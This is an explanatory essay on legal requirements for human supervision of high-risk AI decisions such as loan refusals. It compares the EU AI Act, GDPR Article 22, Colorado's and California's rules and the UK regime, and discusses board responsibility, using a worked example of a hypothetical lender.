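# Mandatory human supervision of critical AI decisions and the responsibility of company boards

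## What human supervision and board responsibility mean

Mandatory human supervision of AI is a legal requirement that a person check, or be able to stop, decisions that an AI system makes or shapes. It applies to critical decisions, which seriously affect someone's life, such as those about loans, jobs, insurance or medical treatment. Statutes call these decisions "high-risk", "significant" or "consequential". The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and California has barred employers from using AI to fire or discipline workers without human oversight, as Kobie (2026) reported in *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*. More than forty government policies in the United States required some human involvement in algorithmic decisions when Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) wrote *Humans in the Loop*.

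Company law approaches the same decisions through the board of directors. It places the board at the head of a company and holds the directors responsible for how they oversee it. Both bodies of law apply when a company relies for its critical decisions on a system that its directors, and often its own staff, cannot inspect. The question then is what a duty to supervise can achieve and who is able to carry it out.

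*Human oversight* means any arrangement in which people monitor an AI system and can intervene in it, whether or not they see each decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that oversight is "meaningful" only if the person's involvement improves the decisions and is more than a formality.

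### Systems that decide, recommend or act

Some systems make decisions themselves. Michigan's unemployment agency used one, called MIDAS, to find benefit fraud. According to Crootof and colleagues, no person took part at any stage: MIDAS flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often nobody monitored, charged the claimants with fraud and, if no answer came, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds.

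Other systems only recommend, and a person makes the final decision, but in practice these can differ little from systems that decide by themselves. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool. Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* uses the term "quasi-automation" for cases where the human does little more than rubber-stamp the output. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Frequent agreement does not prove such bias, since people would also often agree with a good tool. The EDPS nonetheless advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were deciding by itself.

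An *AI agent* works towards a goal in many steps, choosing each one based on the last. In lending, an agent might request bank statements, calculate what the applicant can afford, write the refusal and send it. If it misreads an irregular income at the start, the error carries through to a letter that looks normal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a person cannot approve every action in such a long task. People who supervise agents need a record of the actions taken and a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones.

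A hypothetical lender decides 100,000 loan applications a year using a system it bought from a developer. The system is *opaque*, meaning that the lender's staff cannot see why it produced a given output. It recommends refusing 30,000 applications. In 1,500 of those cases (5%), the recommendation is wrong because the applicant met the lender's own standards, but nobody knows in advance which cases these are. Over 250 working days, that averages 120 recommended refusals a day, six of them wrong.

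### In the loop, on the loop and after the event

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person must prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person must authorise consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's responses become training data. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) make the terms more precise by asking, in effect, what happens if the person does nothing.

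With a *human in the loop*, no decision takes effect until a person acts. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate. For example, a judge may receive a computer's estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, but the defendant is not sentenced until the judge passes sentence. With a *human on the loop*, the system runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene, more like a switch than a gate. Baum and Laux give the example of an operator who monitors a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and steps in when something looks wrong.

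*Review after the event* covers decisions that have already taken effect, as when a manager checks the week's log every Friday. It comes too late to prevent a wrong decision, but it can change how the system treats later applicants, and the company may reopen the old case. The category depends on whether the decision has taken effect, not on how much time has passed. If the lender held all its letters until the Friday check, the reviewer could still stop a wrong one, and Baum and Laux would class that as live oversight with a delay.

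Suppose the lender's only reviewer is off sick for a day. With a human in the loop, 120 refusals wait for review. With a human on the loop, all 120 go out with nobody there to stop them. With review after the event, they would have gone out even if the reviewer had been at work, and someone reads some of them later.

Each form of human supervision has drawbacks. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, approving each decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when volumes are high. Monitoring depends on people staying alert, and their attention fades. Reviewing aggregate results works at any scale but detects harm to individuals late. The work recommends combining these methods according to the stakes, with individual approval only for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people.

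People can also set limits before the system runs. Baum and Laux point out that a driver cannot supervise emergency braking as it happens, but someone can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. The lender could forbid automatic refusals when income data are missing. Setting limits in advance and reviewing aggregate results are the forms of control that are easiest for a board to use.

Including a person in each decision guarantees little by itself. Baum and Laux argue that a person who clicks "approve" on every case without judging any of them is not overseeing the system, and that someone who watches the system attentively and can stop it may protect people better. Their argument is conceptual and they did not measure the difference, but it explains why a rule that only requires a person to be present can fail.

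### From the developer to the board

The *developer* (the "provider" in the EU AI Act) builds or sells the system and controls its design. The lender is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system to make or shape decisions. A *reviewer* at the lender checks, approves or reverses individual outputs. Management hires and trains the reviewers, sets their workload and decides when they may depart from the system's recommendation.

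The board sits above management. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves strategy and large commitments, decides how much risk the company will accept, and questions management about results. Directors do not run the company from day to day. They act together, by vote, and usually meet a handful of times a year to discuss papers that management has prepared. The lender's directors may never see any of the 30,000 refusals, and they affect applicants only indirectly, through decisions such as the budget for reviewers or whether to buy or drop the system. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) treats board votes, strategies and policies as the institution's own actions, for which it can bear responsibility.

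Management's choices largely determine what a human reviewer can do. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which pursued welfare recipients for supposed overpayments, staff could in theory reject the automated debt notices, but management set targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. Both cases come from government, but a private lender that judges its reviewers on files closed per hour would create the same pressure.

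Reviewers' findings also have to reach management. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks organisations to track how often reviewers detect errors and how often they override the system, and to report the figures to management. It also asks that top management be trained and that operators be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and does not bind companies.

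Directors may also use AI for their own decisions, which is separate from supervising the company's systems. In *AI in the boardroom*, Davison (2026) quotes a South African specialist who says the country's law requires humans to make corporate decisions.

### Four meanings of "responsibility"

Someone who calls a person "responsible" for a wrong refusal may mean that the person had a *duty* to prevent it, had *control* over it (the knowledge and power to bring about a different result), must *explain* it, or must *pay* compensation or a fine.

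The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsibility" in 1968, and later writers have rearranged his list. Porter and colleagues distinguish causing an outcome, holding a role with duties attached, being legally liable and being morally responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, treat the duty to explain one's actions as a separate kind of responsibility. In these accounts, control is mainly a condition of blame. According to Porter and colleagues, people are morally responsible for something only if they could have chosen not to bring it about and could reasonably have foreseen its consequences.

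The central puzzle of mandatory supervision is that a law can require human control without making anyone capable of it. A statute can order the lender to have a person review each refusal, give applicants reasons and compensate those it wrongly turns away, and the lender owes all of this from the day the statute takes effect. But the statute cannot enable a reviewer to tell which six of today's 120 refusals are wrong. The law can demand the means of control, such as time, training, information and authority, and it can ban systems that nobody manages to supervise. Someone still has to make the supervision work, and they may fail while the duty remains in force.

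The duty to explain raises part of the same difficulty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who uses AI and cannot explain her own diagnosis to a patient. The lender, too, can owe an applicant an explanation that nobody on its staff can give.

Sources disagree about how much the missing control matters. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) cites an argument by Fraser and Suzor that accountability is coherent only if the responsible entity has knowledge and control at the same time. Porter and colleagues say that a role should be achievable with the abilities and support its holder has; expecting a driver to take over instantly from an automated car fails that test. Yet the law has long held employers liable for wrongs their employees commit, and manufacturers liable for defective products, without requiring personal fault. Such rules compensate victims and give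 whoever chose the arrangement a reason to improve it. The objection therefore has less force against the lender, which chose the system and can stop using it, than against a reviewer who did not choose the system and cannot stop its use.

Blame nevertheless tends to fall on the person nearest the accident. The researcher M.C. Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had been watching a television show. Porter and colleagues accept that she was negligent, but she alone was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures. After the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors, investigators found that a confusing steering display had contributed. Crootof and colleagues report that the US Navy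 charged the captain with homicide, then installed a modified version of the same navigation system across its destroyers. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), responsibility in such cases has fallen on the people closest to the accident rather than those with control.

At the lender, the reviewer is the person closest to the decision. The developer can change the model, and management and the board can stop using it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) observes that a person may have authority but limited information. This is true of the lender's directors, who can withdraw the system but have almost no way of knowing why it refused a particular applicant.

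### Why the law wants a person there

Crootof and colleagues criticize policymakers for rarely saying what they want the human to do, and list nine possible roles, including preserving someone's job. For critical decisions, the four most important purposes of human supervision are catching errors, letting people contest decisions, keeping someone answerable, and respecting the person affected.

Human review seems to have reduced errors in MIDAS. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. However, the cases that reached reviewers may have differed from the rest, and a process that wrongly accuses 44% of the people it flags is still terrible. The EDPS says an organisation should not put a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

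To contest a decision, an applicant needs the reasons for it and someone with the power to reopen the file. Naming a person on a form is not enough to make them answerable. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person may fairly bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without these, the person merely takes on liability for others.

Respect is harder to define. Some argue that letting a machine decide a serious matter treats a person as an object, even when the decision is correct, and that a human decision-maker avoids this simply by being human. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version more acceptable, in which the human helps by considering individual circumstances or hearing a challenge. They also cite a study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, though how the data had been gathered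 mattered far more.

These purposes can call for different rules. To catch as many of the 1,500 errors as possible, the lender should concentrate its reviewers on the refusals most likely to be wrong and leave the rest unreviewed. If respect requires a human decision, a person must consider all 30,000 refusals, including the 28,500 that are correct. A right to contest requires reviewers only for applicants who object, but each of those cases deserves more time and a reviewer new to the case. Keeping someone answerable calls for a manager senior enough to suspend the system. The lender has limited reviewer hours, and a statute that requires only that a human review the decision does not specify how to use them.

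## Deciding which AI decisions count as critical

Anyone drafting a law that requires human supervision must first decide which decisions are serious enough to cover and how much an AI system must contribute to a decision before the law applies. The second choice matters because a loan application may pass through a fraud filter, a scoring model and a loan officer before it is refused. The European Union, Colorado and California have chosen differently on both points, so the same lender can be covered by one law but not another.

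### Uses, effects or domains

The EU's AI Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Annex III groups them into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. One of these uses is evaluating people's creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, except to detect financial fraud. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so a developer can usually work it out before selling the system. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027.

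The list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act is fairly predictable, but it has gaps. It covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not in car or home insurance, and it has no entry for private landlords choosing between tenants. The European Commission can add uses within the list's eight areas, but adding a ninth area would need new legislation.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, looks at a decision's effects instead. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has "legal effects" for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The GDPR gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. Nobody has to amend this test when a new use appears, and the landlord's and car insurer's decisions could both meet it. The drawback is uncertainty about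 lesser effects, such as a lower credit limit or a week's delay, and the company is the first to judge whether its own decisions meet the test.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, starts from a list of domains: education, employment, housing, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. A decision is "consequential" if it concerns a person's access to one of these, or their eligibility, selection or compensation. Prices and other terms count only if they are reasonably likely to limit, delay, effectively deny or otherwise fundamentally alter access. A slightly higher interest rate therefore probably falls outside the Act, while a rate that drives the applicant away falls inside. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's rules cover five of the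 same domains, without insurance or public benefits, and only the "provision or denial" of a service.

Colorado's list omits policing and immigration. A 2024 law that never took effect included legal services, but ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) notes that the legislature dropped them when it replaced that law. The Act also has exemptions within some of the domains it lists. It treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to an existing Colorado statute on algorithms. Most of the Act does not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, which include most hospitals and health insurers, except when they make employment decisions. The Act therefore mostly does not govern a Denver hospital's treatment decisions, even though health care is one of its seven domains.

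In *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), the consumer groups EPIC, CFA and Fairplay asked Colorado to broaden its reading of "consequential decision" to include any use that could meaningfully affect a person's safety or well-being. Their examples included ranking employees for layoffs, scoring drivers for car insurance and limiting how often a patient receives care. They also wanted the consumer's perception, not the company's, to determine whether an outcome was adverse. That would stop companies from escaping the rules by defining adverse outcomes narrowly, but a lender has to know in advance whom to notify, and it cannot predict how 100,000 applicants will perceive its decisions.

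### Failures that involve no individual decision

Article 22 of the GDPR and the Colorado Act apply only to decisions about a person. Suppose an electricity company uses AI to balance the load on its network and the system wrongly disconnects a substation. Thousands of people lose power, but the system made no decision about any of them and used none of their personal data. Colorado's definition requires technology that processes personal data, so it does not cover the disconnection, and neither does Article 22.

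Annex III does better, covering AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The weak point is the term "safety component", because an electricity company might describe its system as an efficiency tool. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk classification address similar relabelling by makers of regulated products, such as toys and medical devices. Paul, Weiss reports that calling a component a "performance optimiser" will not avoid the high-risk category if a realistic failure would create a physical hazard. A drafter would do well to take the same approach to infrastructure, starting from what happens when the system fails.

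Many lenders can also make the same error at once. A person wrongly refused credit by one lender can normally try another, but if ten lenders have bought the same model, all ten may refuse her for the same mistaken reason. Each refusal counts as a separate decision, and none of the three definitions accounts for how many institutions depend on one model.

### How much the AI must contribute

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court thereby rejected a literal reading of "solely", under which a single click by a bank clerk would be enough to avoid the article. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, which had scored the probability that a woman would repay her debts. A bank then refused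 her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision, but the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's final step counted, the bank would owe the applicant an explanation of a score it could not explain, while the agency, which could explain it, would owe her nothing under Article 22. Under the ruling, actual reliance on the score matters more than who signs the decision. The Court did not define how much reliance counts as "strongly". A lender whose staff follow a score 99% of the time is presumably covered, but one whose staff follow it 70% of the time, with reasons, is much harder to classify.

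Colorado's law requires less reliance on AI. An AI output "materially influences" a decision if it is more than a *de minimis* (trivially small) factor and also affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring, recommending or narrowing the options. Incidental and clerical uses do not count. The 2024 law had covered outputs that were merely capable of altering a decision, but ZwillGen notes that the new law requires an actual effect. The change came out of negotiations held under federal pressure. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado narrows its AI law but the FTC says that's not enough* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order criticising state laws on algorithmic discrimination, and a federal lawsuit that led to a stay on enforcing the 2024 law.

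It is hard to prove that a recommendation actually affected a loan decision. Strict proof would require knowing what the loan officer would have decided without it, and nobody knows that for a single application.

California sets the highest threshold of the three American versions. The technology must "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan lists three conditions for that involvement. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, weigh it against other relevant information, and be free to decide differently as a result. If the reviewer meets all three, the rules do not apply. CCIA, a technology trade association, complained in its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026) that Colorado's "non-de minimis" threshold was significantly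 lower than California's.

### Adding a reviewer to leave the law's scope

A law that stops applying once a human is involved gives companies a reason to involve one as cheaply as possible. The lender could hire one person to confirm its 120 recommended refusals a day, which allows four minutes per file in an eight-hour day. If the law covers only "solely automated" decisions and a court reads that phrase literally, the law no longer covers these refusals. Most of the 1,500 wrong refusals would probably still go out, and the applicants would lose whatever notice, explanation or right of appeal the law had provided.

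California's three conditions are meant to prevent this, and they do exclude a reviewer who has no power to change the result. But the lender itself first decides whether its reviewer meets them. If it decides that the reviewer does, these rules don't require it to notify applicants, who then have little reason to ask. The lender may also have reviewed the wrong files. If it checks only its refusals, it still approves up to 70,000 applications with no human involvement, and its system would seem to remain covered for those because California's rules apply to providing a loan as well as denying one. To take every decision out of scope, the single reviewer would have to handle 400 files a day, at a little over a minute each.

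The AI Act leaves much less room for this, since it classifies the system by its purpose before any lender has hired a reviewer. It does contain an exit, Article 6(3), which lets a developer certify that a system in an Annex III area poses no significant risk. The system must meet one of four conditions:

- it performs only a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
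- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless there is "proper human review";
- it performs a preparatory task.

Under the Article's wording, a human signature at the end does not satisfy any of these conditions, and only the third mentions human review. A person who cannot overturn the output could hardly provide a "proper" review. The draft guidelines, as summarized by Paul, Weiss, confirm that the exception is narrow and does not cover any system that profiles people. Predicting from personal data whether an applicant will repay is profiling, so the lender's system stays high-risk regardless of how good the reviewer is. The guidelines also treat an AI agent as a whole, so the developer of a lending agent could not present each of its steps as a harmless preparatory task. The guidelines were still a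 draft in late July 2026.

Developers who rely on Article 6(3) must also document their assessment and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the Council and Parliament kept it. Companies that use this exemption therefore leave a record, which California's exemption does not obviously require.

A fair argument for rewarding human involvement is that a lender has less reason to pay for ten careful reviewers if it would face the same legal duties with none. But the reward only improves decisions if a regulator can tell, at reasonable cost, careful reviewers from those who review in name only. Colorado's rules are largely meant to make companies produce the evidence a regulator needs to do this.

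### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado has no blanket exemption for human-reviewed decisions. ZwillGen thinks a company might still argue that its system has no material influence if a person examines every output alongside the inputs and applies independent judgment. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) offered two standards for such arguments. Under Standard 1, a factor was *de minimis* only if its impact was trifling, and an output was not trivial just because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, an output could be *de minimis* if independent factors played a significantly larger role.

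Under both versions, an output would be presumed to be a material influence if it was a score, recommendation or similar inference about the individual, if the decision-maker saw it (or it filtered what the decision-maker saw), and if it was consistent with the outcome. The company could rebut this presumption. Standard 1 suggested evidence such as a judgment the reviewer recorded before seeing the output. Standard 2 called for an independent review of other substantial information by someone with the authority and understanding to decide. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), companies would find it easier under Standard 2 to claim that a tool fell outside the Act. The Department chose Standard 2 in its October interim draft.

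That draft placed the presumption in Rule 6.1, and the US Chamber of Commerce objected to the condition about consistency. Crenshaw (2026) argued for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the rule confuses correlation with causation. According to Crenshaw, a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the system triggers the presumption, so the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it" and weakens the incentive to conduct human review.

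The lender's figures support part of this. A perfect reviewer who judged all 30,000 files from scratch would still agree with the system on 28,500 of them, or 95%, while a reviewer who always clicked "agree" would reach 100%. In any single file that both refuse, the careful and careless reviewers look identical. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of influence, and it becomes weaker as the system improves.

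The rest of the objection is less convincing. A reviewer can agree with the system and still be wrong, and a wrong refusal made this way also triggers the presumption. The presumption only decides who must produce evidence, and the lender has the logs and access to the reviewer, while the applicant has only a letter. The disputed condition, that the system's output and the outcome agree, also has little effect. It is always met when the system recommends refusal and the applicant is refused, so it mainly excludes cases in which the reviewer overruled the system. Deleting only that condition would have widened the presumption. The Chamber wanted a larger change, replacing the presumption's trigger with the factors that companies could use to rebut it, such as authority and independent review. That would probably leave the attorney general to prove that a review was a formality.

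In July, before the draft rule existed, the consumer groups EPIC, CFA and Fairplay asked the state to make clear that a human "rubber stamp" does not exempt a decision. After the October hearing, EPIC reported that its counsel, Kara Williams, had testified that many of the draft rules would still let companies avoid responsibility. The concern is fair under Standard 2, because a lender that keeps good records of a mediocre review might rebut the presumption and owe the applicant nothing under the Act.

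AFSA, a trade association for consumer lenders, acknowledged in its *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Proposed Rules* (2026) that the deciding factor in high-volume lending is often a written rule, such as a recent bankruptcy or a minimum credit score, rather than a person's analysis of the case. It asked that such cut-offs count as independent factors that rebut the presumption. The October draft accepted hard cut-offs that a company applies consistently. A bankruptcy rule seems unobjectionable, because anyone can check whether there was a bankruptcy. But a credit score is usually the output of another company's model, so a lender that relies on a minimum score could show that its own AI system made no difference only by showing that the other company's did. This is close to the arrangement in the SCHUFA case.

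The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the presumption is now in Rule 6.2, and the next rule gives the example of a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews the candidates and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. That evidence may show that the reviewer had enough time, or that the decision went against the output. The presumption cannot be rebutted if the manager simply hired the top name on a ranked list. In early December the adopted rules were not yet final, and a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI had put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules.

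### What Colorado excludes

The Colorado General Assembly also excluded whole activities from the definition of a consequential decision. Some of these exclusions change little. For example, scheduling, customer service triage and other routine processes are excluded only if they do not materially influence access to a covered service, so a triage system that in effect decides who gets a loan is still covered. Companies mainly gain the assurance that they need not analyse every calendar tool.

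Tools that summarise information for a human reviewer are excluded on a similar condition, that they produce no score, recommendation or other inference that influences the outcome. This condition is harder to apply because what a summary leaves out can determine the outcome. If the lender's system writes "two missed payments" and omits that the applicant paid both a week later, the reviewer will probably refuse the application. The Colorado Department of Law proposed that an "inference" should include any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion. That definition would cover a summary that called the applicant "unreliable", but perhaps not one that gave a misleading selection of true facts. The consumer groups asked for clarification that the Act covers a general chatbot whenever someone uses it to generate a score for a decision.

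Fraud prevention, anti-money-laundering controls and advertising are excluded however much they influence the result. The main argument for excluding fraud and money-laundering controls is secrecy. A bank that explains its fraud signals teaches people how to avoid them, and federal law forbids American banks to tell customers that they have filed a suspicious activity report. Speed also matters, because the money may be gone before anyone reviews the payment. But a separate clause in the same Act already excuses companies from any disclosure that federal law prohibits or that would compromise these programmes. The full exclusion also removes the right to human review, which a company could often provide without revealing how it detects fraud.

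Fraud systems can also do serious harm, as Michigan's MIDAS did. A similar system in Colorado would concern public benefits, which are a covered domain, but its operator could argue that the exclusion for fraud prevention applies. The legislature drew a finer line in the exclusion for sanctions compliance, which includes facial recognition only if its sole purpose is to confirm someone's identity. It could likewise have excluded fraud detection but still covered decisions to deny a benefit or a loan because of detected fraud.

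Companies select advertisements for millions of people, so a right to review each one that a person did not see would be unworkable. But someone who never learns of a cheap loan does not apply for it, so her case will not appear in a later review of refusals. The exclusion for advertising also covers "differentiated product recommendations". Steering an applicant towards an expensive loan may count as recommending a product, which is excluded, or as setting terms that effectively deny her the cheaper loan, which is covered, and the lender will be the first to decide which description applies.

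### The lender under each test

The table assumes that the lender does business in all three places, uses its system to assess creditworthiness, and holds data subject to California's rules. The last assumption often would not hold, because the state's privacy act exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which governs much of what lenders collect from their customers.

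| Test | Is a loan refusal serious enough? | No reviewer | Reviewer clicks "agree" on every file | Reviewer studies each refusal and can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, by its effects | Applies | Probably applies, since the lender draws strongly on the output | Probably does not apply |
| EU AI Act, Annex III (from December 2027) | Yes, as a listed use | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
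| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Yes, as a lending decision | Applies | Applies; the lender has no evidence to rebut the presumption | Presumed to apply; the lender can try to rebut this |
| California's rules | Yes, as the denial of a lending service | Applies | Applies, though the lender judges its own reviewer first | Does not apply to the refusals |

Small changes of fact alter these answers. If the system refuses an applicant because it suspects fraud, Colorado's exclusion may apply, as may the exception for fraud detection in Annex III. Article 22 of the GDPR must still be considered, although it lets member states authorise automated decisions by law, including for monitoring fraud. If the lender instead replaces the AI system with a fixed rule that rejects anyone with a recent bankruptcy, the AI Act probably no longer applies, since it is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules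 written by people. Article 22 still applies because it covers automated processing of any kind, and an applicant refused by a simple rule may need human review as much as one refused by a model.

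## Choosing what the law requires the human to do

A law that covers the lender's refusals must also specify what a human has to do about them. Legislatures have so far taken five approaches: banning purely automated decisions, allowing them with safeguards, requiring companies to build and staff systems so that people can oversee them, granting a human review on request, and reserving the decision for a qualified professional. British public authorities also have an older duty to inform themselves before they sign anything.

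The choice determines who has the duty, whether the human acts before or after the harm, and how many files people read. If a careful review takes twenty minutes, reviewing all 30,000 recommended refusals would take the lender 10,000 hours a year, the work of five full-time reviewers.

### A ban on purely automated decisions

In the SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, although the article reads like a right that a person may choose to use. A company must therefore comply even if no applicant invokes it. The duty falls on the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data, which here is the lender, and perhaps also a credit agency if the lender draws strongly on its score. A person has to make the decision before it takes effect.

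There are three exceptions. A company may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, so a human gets involved after the decision is made. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

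A ban protects people who never complain. Most of the lender's 1,500 wrongly refused applicants don't know that they met its standards, and under a ban someone looks at their files anyway. But a ban applies even when the system makes fewer mistakes than the lender's staff, and making the staff decide could then increase the number of wrong refusals.

The exceptions could also deprive the rule of much of its effect. The lender might argue that 400 applications a day make automation necessary. European data protection regulators have read "necessary" narrowly and ask whether a less intrusive method would work. Hiring five reviewers probably would. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The lender could then use the exception even if hiring reviewers would work, and EU law would be closer to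 the British approach.

### Permission with safeguards

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which Parliament added in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, let organisations make most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards. The organisation must give the person affected information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) dates these safeguards to 5 February 2026.

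The old restrictions now apply mainly to sensitive data. If the lender used health records, it would still need explicit consent or another narrow legal ground. If it uses only income and repayment history, it needs neither. It can send all 30,000 refusals without anyone reading them, and its duty begins when an applicant objects.

The British approach lets a company admit that a machine makes the decisions and spend its reviewers' time on the people who object, whereas a ban gives it a reason to pretend that its staff make them. But the applicant has to start the process, so errors that nobody contests remain.

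Huq notes that the safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even when AI materially influences the outcome. If a loan officer refuses an applicant on the system's advice, the applicant can therefore have fewer rights under Article 22C than if the system had refused them by itself. That may be fair if the officer reviewed the application carefully. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so the government can change which decisions the safeguards cover without a new Act.

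All of these duties fall on the organisation that makes the decision. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised British law for letting AI developers pass liability to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to identify risks. The committee recommended placing responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

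### A duty to build and staff for oversight

Article 14(1) of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended to July 2026). Under Article 14(2), the aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The developer can build a measure into the system, such as a screen that holds each refusal until someone opens the applicant's file. It can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as limiting the number of files per reviewer. Article 14(4) lists what the overseers must be able to do, including reversing an output and stopping the system.

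Under Article 26, the lender, as deployer, must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if the system appears to present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank subject to EU rules on internal governance fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with those rules, so in practice the duty becomes part of the work its board already oversees.

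*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the two articles leave a gap, since developers must specify oversight measures but deployers do not have to carry them out. This reading may go too far, because a regulator could argue that a measure written into the instructions binds anyone who must follow them. The gap is clearer when the instructions are vague. If the developer writes only that "appropriate staff should monitor outputs", the lender can comply fully by putting one trained person at a dashboard.

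Articles 14 and 26 don't require anyone to read any particular refusal. This flexibility makes sense for a law that also covers power stations and exam software, and only the developer can redesign the reviewer's screen. But the flexibility also leaves regulators without an obvious test of compliance. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), tests could range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works. A regulator could use a checklist to confirm that the lender has trained its reviewers, but would need an experiment to find out whether they notice the six wrong refusals a day.

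The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Recital 73, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to come from different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator.

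A second check helps only to the extent that it is independent. Suppose each checker misses one false match in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss one in twenty-five, but if the second checker trusts the first, the pair will miss one in five. Two people who see the same blurred image and the same confidence score will probably fall somewhere in between.

The rule also has a large exception. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities from the second check if they consider it disproportionate. Mistakes by these authorities can deprive people of their liberty.

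None of this binds the lender until 2 December 2027, the start date that the July 2026 amendment (the Digital Omnibus) sets for Annex III systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by EU product legislation, such as medical devices. The technical standards meant to explain the duties in detail had fallen behind schedule, which Gardhouse and colleagues call a key factor in the delay.

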